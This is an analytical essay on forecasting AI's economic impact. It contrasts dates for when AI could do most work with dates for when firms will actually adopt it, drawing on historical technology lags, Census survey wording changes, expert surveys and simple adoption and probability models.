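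Smaller telephone companies had been installing automatic exchanges since the 1890s. They had less manual equipment to replace and fewer procedures to change, which suggests that much of AT&T's delay came from its size and history.

### Lift operators

Of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, only lift operator had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation, according to James Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016). Of the rest, 232 still existed, 32 had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, and five had disappeared because the technology they served had become obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

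Push-button lifts that passengers could operate were on sale by about 1900. For half a century they mostly served small buildings, while tall offices with several busy lifts kept their operators. To switch, owners of these offices needed control systems that could coordinate the lifts and passengers who were willing to ride without an operator. A strike by New York's lift operators and other building staff in 1945 gave owners a further reason to switch, and operatorless lifts spread through office buildings over the next two decades. Although the technology was ready for small apartment houses by 1900, it may not have been ready for skyscrapers until the 1940s, which would make the lag much shorter.

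| Technology | Working version on sale | Partial adoption | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 1880s | Under 5% of factory power in 1899, about half around 1920 | Large productivity gains in the 1920s |
| Automatic telephone switching | 1892 | More than half of the US network by 1940 | AT&T's last manual exchange closed in 1978 |
| Push-button lifts | About 1900 | Office buildings from the 1950s | Occupation gone by 2010 |

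Forecasters should not average these delays and apply the result to AI, since historians study electrification and telephone switching partly because they were slow, and quick replacements get less attention. Pocket scientific calculators went on sale in 1972 and had largely displaced slide rules within about five years. An engineer could start using one the same day, and nobody else in the firm had to change how they worked. A forecast for AI therefore needs to estimate how much of its use individuals can adopt on their own in this way, and how much requires firms to reorganise, as electric motors did in factories.

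### What AI could do and what people use it for

In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published the best-known attempt to measure the present gap between feasible and deployed automation. For computer and mathematical work, they compared 94%, from an older rating of the tasks in O*NET, with 33%, their own measure of how much of the work Claude covers.

A task counts as covered once it appears often enough in work-related use. It receives full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude only assists a person. The economists then average the scores of the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

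By this measure, Claude covered 75% of computer programmers' work and 67% of data entry keyers'. Office and administrative jobs as a whole scored 90% on the theoretical rating, nearly as high as computer and mathematical jobs. Another 30% of workers had no coverage, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

Tasks that Claude only assists with count at half weight. The 33% could therefore mean that Claude automates tasks that take up a third of the working time in computer and mathematical jobs, or that it assists with tasks that take up two thirds of that time and automates none. An adoption question about "work done by AI" would have very different answers in these two cases.

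The ratings also reflect language models as of early 2023. Later models can do more, so a current rating would probably raise the theoretical share and show a larger gap. The older ratings still predict well where people use AI. About 97% of the tasks for which Massenkoff and McCrory observed use fell into categories that the older rating marked as feasible.

#### How much of the gap is delay?

Ratings of what AI could speed up are a poor starting point for measuring an adoption lag, because a firm can't be slow to hand over work that AI can't yet do alone. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) uses a stricter standard. Two language models rated nearly 19,000 O*NET tasks by what AI agents available in October 2026 could do, regardless of employers' habits or the law. By these ratings, agents could take over at least a substantial part of tasks that make up 35.2%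 of working time worldwide. Tasks that agents could complete with a human only assigning the work and accepting the result make up 2.5%.

If these ratings are roughly right, people could completely hand over tasks making up only 2.5% of working time, even if every organisation in the world adopted AI perfectly tomorrow. Partial delegation would save much more time, but people would still have to do or check an essential part of each task. Missing capability, including the lack of a body, therefore accounts for most of the gap between today's economy and one in which AI does most of the work, and slow adoption accounts for the rest.

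Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also compared their ratings with how much people in 101 countries use Claude. They found a strong correlation (r = 0.86) and concluded that use "follows the delegable task base rather than lagging behind it". The correlation supports only part of that claim. It shows that countries with more delegable work use AI more, but it would be just as high if every country used AI for a tenth of the work it could, because comparing countries doesn't reveal a delay they all share.

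### A survey question that changed

The longest-running official measure of adoption in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), the bureau sends it every two weeks to 200,000 businesses drawn from a panel of 1.2 million. From September 2023 the survey asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services".

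Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of firms said they used AI in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to ask about AI in "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 18%. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) points out that the old wording had excluded firms that used AI only for things like marketing or accounts.

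If a forecasting platform had asked when 15% of American firms would use AI, according to the Census Bureau, the bureau's change of survey wording would have made the answer more than a year earlier without any firm changing what it did. With the new wording, the share reached 15% in November 2025. With the old wording, it had risen from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, and at that pace it would have reached 15% in about spring 2027.

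The share has kept rising under the new wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the official series, gives 17.3% for the two weeks to 16 November 2025, 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, the latest value. Firms seem to predict their own AI use well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that more than 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% did by the end of June.

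A second rewording makes the last two values harder to compare with earlier ones. Since 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology, the survey has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first results after the change, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and yes answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused this. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Anyone resolving a question with a 25% or 28% threshold would have to decide whether to include "do not know" answers in the total.

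### Any use, regular use or replaced hours

The Census figures show that adoption is easier to judge than feasibility only once someone has specified what to count. Several surveys of the United States from roughly the same months produced vastly different results.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* compares two surveys. In one, about 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, while in the other, senior leaders' answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau added to its own survey that winter. It finds that workers may use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and that firms may adopt AI without their workers using it for their tasks.

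| What counts as adoption | Share, autumn 2025 to early 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The labour force works at a firm that has adopted AI | 78% | *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* |
| Workers use generative AI for work | 41% | *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* |
| Firms use AI in any business function, weighted by number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
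| Firms use AI in any business function | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms use AI in producing goods or services | 10% | EIG |
| Firms have reduced employment because of AI | 2% | Bonney and colleagues |

A question asking only whether "most of the US economy has adopted AI" could therefore have resolved yes based on the first row, even though the figure in the last row was 2%.

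These surveys mostly record any use at all, however slight. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. In that survey, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that an October revision covering nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries raised the share of firms using AI to 78%. The executives still credited AI with adding only 0.2% to annual productivity growth.

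The share of firms counted as adopters would be much lower if AI had to be part of their main operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had attended the bank's programme for small business owners. In the survey, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are not typical of all small businesses, but that affects the contrast between the two figures less than the figures themselves.

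#### Counting hours

The requirement closest to "AI does most of the work" is that AI does a given share of the work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) separates a task, such as reviewing contracts, from its instances, such as reviewing one contract. In the paper's economic model, firms adopt AI instance by instance, so a firm may review some contracts with AI and others without it. A survey could therefore ask what share of instances AI handles, but no survey in the table measures this.

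Hours of work replaced are even harder to measure, because firms often automate work that new hires would have done. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, two of the companies said AI had eliminated a role and someone had lost their job as a result, while about two thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.

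Suppose a firm has 100 clerks, its workload doubles, and AI handles all of the extra work. The firm still employs 100 clerks, so a measure of jobs lost gives zero, even though AI does half of the work by volume. Calculating how many hours AI replaced requires an estimate of how many clerks the firm would have hired without it, and the firm might have hired none and turned the extra customers away. An adoption definition based on replaced hours therefore needs a counterfactual, just as an "if deployed" clause does. A definition based on the share of task instances done by AI doesn't, because it compares what AI and people did in the same month.

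### Do the old delays apply to AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades even if its capabilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products, users' adoption of those products, and diffusion, in which organisations and institutions change to make good use of them. They argue that diffusion can go no faster than people, firms and laws can change, and they cite the electrification of factories as a precedent. They also note that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, while it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

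The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a December 2025 essay that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that AI lacks the necessary capabilities. Firms hire people all the time, even though a new employee needs months to learn the business and may turn out to be bad at the job. An AI as capable as a good employee could read the firm's files and messages within minutes, and the firm could make as many copies of a successful one as it wanted. Such an AI would also integrate itself into the firm, so Patel expects it to spread faster than any human workforce could. He concludes that if firms aren't buying AI workers on a large scale, the AI isn't yet good enough.

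Dario Amodei took a position between these two in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He described two fast exponentials, one in what models can do and another in their spread through the economy. He expected models to spread much faster than earlier technologies, but not instantly. Large companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool months after start-ups do, he said, because the tool has to pass legal and security reviews and managers have to persuade thousands of developers to use it. As evidence of fast adoption, he cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025.

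#### Access was instant, use was not

Software removes part of the old delay. A factory owner had to wait for power lines and a telephone company had to build exchanges, while anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT the week it appeared in November 2022. But three years later, only 18% of American firms reported using AI in any function. Larger firms are more likely to use it, the opposite of what AT&T's history suggests. Willison's chart of the Census data, which averages six surveys up to early October 2026, shows 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees using AI, compared with just over 20% of those with five to nine.

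Large firms may have more departments where somebody could be using AI, so their lead doesn't show that they reorganise faster. The answers don't distinguish a bank with one AI pilot from a bank that has rebuilt its operations.

Differences in adoption between workers in the same job are more informative. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow", because people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it. Two accountants with the same tasks have access to much the same AI at much the same price. If one uses it and the other doesn't, the limits of the model can't be the whole explanation. Habit, training and what each employer encourages must matter as well, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than Patel's.

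#### What gets in the way

The 66 Anthropic interviews, in which researchers coded about 300 uses of AI, give a rough count of the obstacles. Inc. Russia reports that 55% of the uses had increased the amount or quality of work, while 19% had produced no clear benefit so far. That 19% is made up of 6% where other steps in the process had cancelled the gain, 5% where checking the output had taken up the time saved, and 8% where the effect was uncertain.

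Interviewees made 49 mentions of the volume of output that people had to check, 43 of resistance from staff, and 42 of the need for expert review and testing. They mentioned sceptical clients 13 times and regulators only four times. Every company in the sample was already a paying customer of Anthropic, so the sample excluded firms whose regulators had forbidden them to use AI. The low number for regulators therefore doesn't show that law is unimportant.

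One company hoped AI would let it avoid 90% of its planned hiring of application processors. Management said two minutes was enough to check each application after the automation, but staff kept spending more than ten, so the company needs at least five times as many hours as it planned for. Staff at another company resisted an AI agent that was already in use, and management withdrew it. If management at the first company was right about the two minutes, the obstacle in both cases was the organisation.

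The two kinds of checking account for 91 of the 134 mentions of the three most common obstacles. If people check the output because the AI makes serious mistakes, the AI doesn't yet do the job unaided, and Patel is right that the problem is capability. If they keep checking from habit or because nobody has told them to stop, Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Interviewees rarely distinguish between these reasons, and the staff themselves may not know which applies.

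Managers' willingness to use AI seems to depend on the kind of work. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity and randomly varied the kind of work. On a five-point scale, managers were 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee when the work required judgement and context than when it was standardised. These are stated intentions about a hypothetical case, but they suggest that firms will give AI standardised work first, and that reaching a threshold of "most work" will depend on the tasks managers trust AI with last.

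#### AI that integrates itself

Anthropic is about the best place to look for AI integrating itself into an organisation, because its staff know the technology, have early access to the strongest models and want the technology to succeed. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company wrote more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts.

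However, the agents' work was still limited by how much people could read and respond to. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff began to build tools for monitoring the agents instead. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person to respond, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

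Anthropic reorganised much of its work around agents within a couple of years, which counts against a forty-year lag. The owners of a factory in 1900 could not have rebuilt it that fast even if they had wanted to. But Anthropic ran into the limit of human attention almost at once, and this counts against the claim that current AI can integrate itself. It is unclear how far other companies can copy the reorganisation, because Anthropic is young and, like the small telephone companies of the 1890s, had few old procedures to replace.

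New firms can bring automation into an industry even if existing firms are slow to adopt it. If an old insurer won't redesign its work, a start-up built around AI can take its customers. The speed of adoption then depends on how fast customers switch. They may switch quickly for software but slowly for hospitals, where a newcomer needs buildings, licences and a reputation.

#### Two measures of diffusion

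Amodei's claim of a second fast exponential fits some measures of diffusion but not others. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, while the share of American firms that use AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in just under eleven months, a factor of 1.4. Revenue can grow faster because it also rises when existing customers use far more AI, as Anthropic's own staff do. Revenue is an imperfect measure too, since it covers one company, which may be winning customers from its rivals.

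The comparison with electrification also depends on the measure. David's 5% and 50% are shares of factory power, which are closer to a share of work done than to a share of firms that own a motor. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for 1.5 hours a week, just under 4% of a forty-hour week. By that measure, AI at work in early 2026 was about as far along as electric motors were in 1899, although by the Census series it would be much further along. The parallel is loose, because executives are not typical workers and an hour spent using AI is not an hour of work that AI has taken over.

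None of these figures can settle how quickly firms would adopt AI that met a strict feasibility definition, because no such AI exists yet. Patel's argument concerns a system as capable as a good employee, while every adoption figure describes systems that need supervision. Evidence could come from the 2.5% of working time that Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño think AI can already take over completely. Limited capability wouldn't explain a delay in handing over this work, so the time firms take to do it would measure little besides the adoption lag. The lag might be longer for larger jobs, however. Their ratings suggest that work AI can take over completely is most common among tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and a firm can hand over a task that short without rearranging much else.

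## How far apart do forecasters place the two dates?

If organisations need years to hand over work that AI can already do, forecasts of feasibility and adoption should lie years apart. The dates people most often quote from surveys of AI researchers, 2047 and 2116, are both forecasts of feasibility, so the gap between them is not evidence of this delay.

### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers the two questions four times. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

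| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, as AI Impacts first did. Grace and colleagues later revised it to 2060 after slightly changing their code and cleaning the data better.

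For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from, but Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so even the newest figures reflect opinions from before the models of 2025 and 2026.

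The gap between the two dates has changed too much between survey rounds to be researchers' estimate of how long organisations take to adopt technology. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later and the HLMI date moved one year earlier, which widened the gap by 29 years. In 2023, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the gap shrank by 35 years.

The size of the gap also depends on the probability used. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, only ten years apart. Because different people answered the two questions (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL), the survey doesn't show that any individual researcher expects a gap of 69 years.

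### How many answers become one date

Half the respondents estimated the probability that the milestone would arrive within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The others estimated how many years it would take to reach probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves.

This difference in format alone had a large effect. In 2023, people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

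The question format matters even more for FAOL. The 50% date of 2116 was 93 years away at the time of the survey, but respondents given fixed years were usually asked about no more than 50 years ahead. Beyond that, their curves depend on the shape that Grace and colleagues chose to fit.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. For example, suppose five researchers give the probability that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2070 as 90%, 80%, 60%, 10% and 5%. The mean is 49%, so averaging the forecasts gives a 50% date after 2070, while the median is 60%, which gives a date before 2070. Neither method is wrong, and they can give dates many years apart when opinions are this divided.

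### Why is the date for occupations so late?

Grace and colleagues say that they do not know. Their survey does allow a rough check of several possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If a respondent thinks there is a 30% chance that a war or a ban will permanently stop AI research, her overall probability of FAOL reaches 50% only when her probability assuming no disruption reaches 71% (0.5 / 0.7), which could be decades later. With a 5% chance of disruption, the threshold is 53%, and the date hardly changes. Disruption alone therefore explains a 69-year gap only if many respondents thought it quite likely.

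Another possible explanation is that "occupation" made people think of physical work. The survey counts against this, because respondents also named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), the sciences (77), skilled healthcare jobs (56) and management (49). These include non-physical work, such as mathematics, as well as physical work, such as surgery. Respondents also expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, much earlier than 2116.

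The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined the job hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts could test this by asking the HLMI question after the same job questions.

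Finally, some respondents may have dated adoption despite the instruction not to. Grace and colleagues suggested this in their January 2024 preprint but left it out of the corresponding passage in the 2025 journal version. A lag of 69 years would be long compared with the four decades for electric motors, but FAOL covers every occupation, including the last to be automated, and AT&T closed its last manual exchange 86 years after the first automatic one. A respondent who had adoption in mind could therefore reasonably have given a date like 2116.

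Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median researcher's area would get there in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL, so the FAOL date most needs explaining.

### RAND's reading of the survey

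In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but AI Impacts requires only that the machines "could be built".

Mistakenly reading HLMI as requiring only capability, and FAOL as requiring deployment too, makes the two survey dates seem much more consistent, because a 69-year gap would then be unsurprising.

A labour ministry might postpone its plans in the mistaken belief that experts have forecast a gap of about 70 years between the arrival of AI that can do everything and the end of paid work.

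Sarma and colleagues also mention the question about full automation when they discuss framing effects, in which different wordings of a question produce different answers. Framing is a better explanation of the gap, but it conflicts with their description of FAOL. The gap may come from the wording if HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, but if FAOL requires deployment, they are different events and the gap needs no such explanation.

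### What other forecasts depend on

Other forecasts of advanced AI use thresholds that differ in several ways at once. The dates below are medians, except in the last row, which gives a forecast for a fixed year.

| Forecast | Date | What has to happen | Must anyone use the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | Around 2030 or a little later | AI could replace the coders at one leading AI project | No |
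| Cybernews poll of AI researchers | About 2029–2031 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Early 2030s | One system passes four tests and somebody announces it | No |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2050 | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It must be on sale |
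| Forecasting Research Institute, work hours | 18% in 2030 | Generative AI assists with that share of US work hours | Yes |

The AI Futures Project's date is its forecasters' view at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes better than the best human coders in 2027. One company can replace its coders without any other company adopting anything, so the date can be early even if the rest of the economy changes slowly.

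The Cybernews poll is the least reliable. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 103 researchers answered it online in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The poll's definition of AGI has no cost condition and does not require anyone to use the system. Even so, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expect it soon must also expect a breakthrough soon.

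#### The panel's AGI date is conditional

The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 applies only if a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The unconditional median is later than 2050, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different experts.

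The researchers' date for HLMI is eight years earlier than this one, even though HLMI is much harder to reach in several respects. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and requires AI to be cheaper than people. The panel's definition covers only non-physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and lets it cost five times as much as a person. It is stricter in comparing AI with top professionals, and the panel has to notice and agree that AGI exists, which could take time. But a large part of the gap probably comes from differences between the people who answered.

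Economic changes can also come before the AGI date. Sarma and colleagues report that the panel's median expert expects AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". The median expert expects AGI ten years later, so the panel evidently thinks that less capable AI can change a great deal if people use it. A "technology of the century" is presumably less than an agricultural or industrial revolution, so this isn't a forecast of transformative AI by 2040.

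#### Feasibility and adoption in the same year

Two forecasts for 2030 come closer to showing the gap between what AI could do and what people will use it for. Mertens and colleagues estimate that if recent trends continue, the best language models will be able to complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Portfolio reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10%.

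The extrapolation by Mertens and colleagues is easy to check roughly. In the third quarter of 2025, the failure rate was a little under 30% and was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, it would fall to between 6% and 9% by mid-2030, for a success rate of 91% to 94%. This assumes the trend lasts another five years, and the last few percent may include the hardest cases.

Subtracting one forecast from the other still doesn't give an adoption gap. The 88–97% is a success rate on text-based tasks chosen because language models could help with them, whereas the 18% is a share of all work hours, including those of roofers and waiters. An hour may also count as "assisted" if AI drafts one email in it, so if the forecast is right, AI will have taken over much less than 18% of the work.

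No group in the table gave dates for both when AI could do the work and when it will, using the same threshold. The gap between those dates would be a direct forecast of the adoption lag. Without both, a forecaster has to estimate one date from the other.

### From a feasible share to an actual share

One way to make the conversion is to use Chen's formula, in which the share of tasks that AI does is the share it could do multiplied by the fraction of those that firms have handed over. Suppose that AI can do 60% of all tasks in year 0, and that firms hand them over along an S-shaped curve:

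d(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 8)))

Here d(t) is the fraction of feasible tasks that firms have automated by year t. The 8 is the year when d(t) reaches one half. The 0.5 sets the speed of adoption, so the ratio of automated to not-yet-automated feasible tasks grows by a factor of about 1.65 (e^0.5) each year.

| Year | Fraction of feasible tasks handed over | Share of all tasks that AI does |
|---|---|---|
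| 0 | 1.8% | 1% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 7% |
| 8 | 50% | 30% |
| 12 | 88.1% | 53% |

The question "When could AI do half of all tasks?" has resolved by year 0, because AI can do 60% of them by then. "When will AI do half of all tasks?" resolves a little after year 11, when firms have handed 83% of the feasible tasks to AI (0.5 / 0.6). The adoption lag is therefore at least 11 years.

The lag would be shorter if more tasks were feasible to automate, because firms could automate half of all tasks without including the most awkward ones. Reaching half would take 9 years if 80% of tasks were feasible and almost 16 years if 51% were.

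AI would also keep improving while firms adopted it. If the feasible share rose from 60% by four percentage points a year, AI would do half of all tasks after about 8.3 years. On this adoption curve, AI couldn't reach half before year 8, because even if it could do everything, firms would have handed over only half of the tasks by then. The 8.3-year estimate is probably too short, since it assumes that a task that becomes feasible in year 7 is immediately as widely automated as one that has been feasible for seven years.

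#### How fast should the curve rise?

The speed of 0.5 is an assumption, and different data give different speeds. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. An S-curve through those two points has a speed of about 0.5. Electric motors went from just under 5% of American factory power in 1899 to about half around 1920, which gives a speed of about 0.14. Generative AI assisted with about 4.1% of American work hours in November 2024, and a rise to the panel's forecast of 18% by the middle of 2030 gives about 0.29.

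The next table uses each speed in the same example, with 60% of tasks feasible and 1.8% of those handed over at the start.

| Source of the speed | Speed | Years until AI does half of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| American firms that use AI, 2025–2026 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Experts' forecast of assisted work hours, 2024–2030 | 0.29 | 19 |
| Electric motors in factories, 1899–1920 | 0.14 | 40 |

The example therefore gives a lag of one to four decades. The fastest speed is the weakest guide to how quickly firms hand over work to AI, because a firm counts as a user if one department has tried it. The slowest speed is based on a share of work done, which is the right kind of measure, but AI may spread through offices more easily than motors spread through factories. The middle speed depends on a forecast and on a standard that a single AI-drafted email might meet.

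All three calculations also assume that firms eventually hand over every feasible task. Under Chen's ceiling of 80%, AI would never reach half.

### Multiplying the conditions

The other way to convert the dates is to multiply probabilities. It suits a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether AI will do most office work by 2040. A forecaster might estimate, for example:

- a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2040
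- a 70% chance that the law will permit it by then, if AI is able to do it
- a 50% chance that firms will have handed over most of the work, if AI is able to do it and the law permits it

The probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. She would therefore answer 60% to the feasibility question and 21% to the adoption question.

To get dates, she has to repeat the exercise for other years. These figures are invented too.

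| By | AI is able | Law permits, if able | Firms hand over, if able and permitted | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 40% | 60% | 30% | 7% |
| 2040 | 60% | 70% | 50% | 21% |
| 2050 | 80% | 80% | 75% | 48% |
| 2060 | 90% | 85% | 90% | 69% |

She gives feasibility a 50% chance by about 2038 and adoption a 50% chance by about 2051, so her median dates are 13 years apart. The later conditions become more likely over time because legislators and firms have longer to act.

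The word "if" is essential because AI will do most office work only if it is able to and the law permits it. The unconditional probability of adoption by 2040, 21%, already includes those two conditions. If she answered the last question with 21% instead of 50%, she would count them twice and arrive at about 9% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.21). This mistake is easy to make because people often estimate how likely something is without first imagining that the earlier steps have succeeded.

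### A ten-step chain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a much longer list of conditions in their entry to the Open Philanthropy contest, with ten things that must all happen by 2043 for transformative AGI to exist on their reading of the contest's definition.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% |
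| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| The production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%, even though seven of them are 60% or higher. For a 50% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, the geometric mean of the ten would have to be about 93%, compared with about 58% in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate.

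#### Are the steps correlated?

A common objection to such chains is that success at one step makes success at the others more likely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls ignoring this the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each would have given Trump about a 2% chance overall. He won the nomination, and each hurdle he cleared was evidence that he would clear the next.

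If AI matched people and ran for less than $25 an hour, investors would have enormous incentives to pay for chip factories and power stations, and AI could help engineers design robots.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they have already allowed for this, since each of their probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the steps do not need to be independent. They add that reaching even 10% overall would require probabilities for the individual steps that seem unreasonably high to them.

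The reply is right that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid however strongly the steps are correlated. But the probabilities themselves could be wrong, because it is hard to imagine a world in which several unprecedented things have already happened and then estimate what would happen next. Someone could reasonably think 60% is too low for robots in a world with cheap AGI, and 46% too low for chips and power.

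Raising the figure for robots to 80% and the figure for chips and power to 70% would only double the total to 0.8%. The first three steps, which cover the algorithms, the speed of learning and the price, multiply to 3.8%, and no later step can increase that. Anyone who disputes the estimate therefore has to dispute at least one of those three.

Fast learning may not be a necessary step. An AI that learned no faster than a person could still gain decades of experience in a year if thousands of copies learned in parallel and shared the results. If that route had a 50% chance of working whenever the original step failed, the 40% probability would rise to 70% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5).

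The 16% price estimate also dates from 2023 and rests partly on how fast Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve. The cost of reaching a fixed test score has fallen much faster than that, but the best models have become more expensive to run, so it is unclear how much this trend would lower the cost of running the first AGI.

If we assign 40% to the price step and use the higher figures for the learning, robot and chip steps, the overall probability is 3.5%. That is nearly nine times the original estimate, but still far below the odds many AI researchers give.

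#### How much of the 0.4% comes from deployment?

The total is low partly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require transformative AGI to operate at scale. The steps most closely tied to this requirement are the growth of chip and power production and the absence of obstructive regulation. Without those two steps, the total rises from 0.4% to about 1.2%, slightly above the limit in their paper's title.

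So requiring deployment cuts their probability to about a third (0.46 × 0.7 = 0.32). This is close to the combined effect of permission and adoption in the invented office example, 0.35. The separation between feasibility and deployment is imperfect, because some regulation would prevent companies from building AGI at all, which would also delay the feasibility date.
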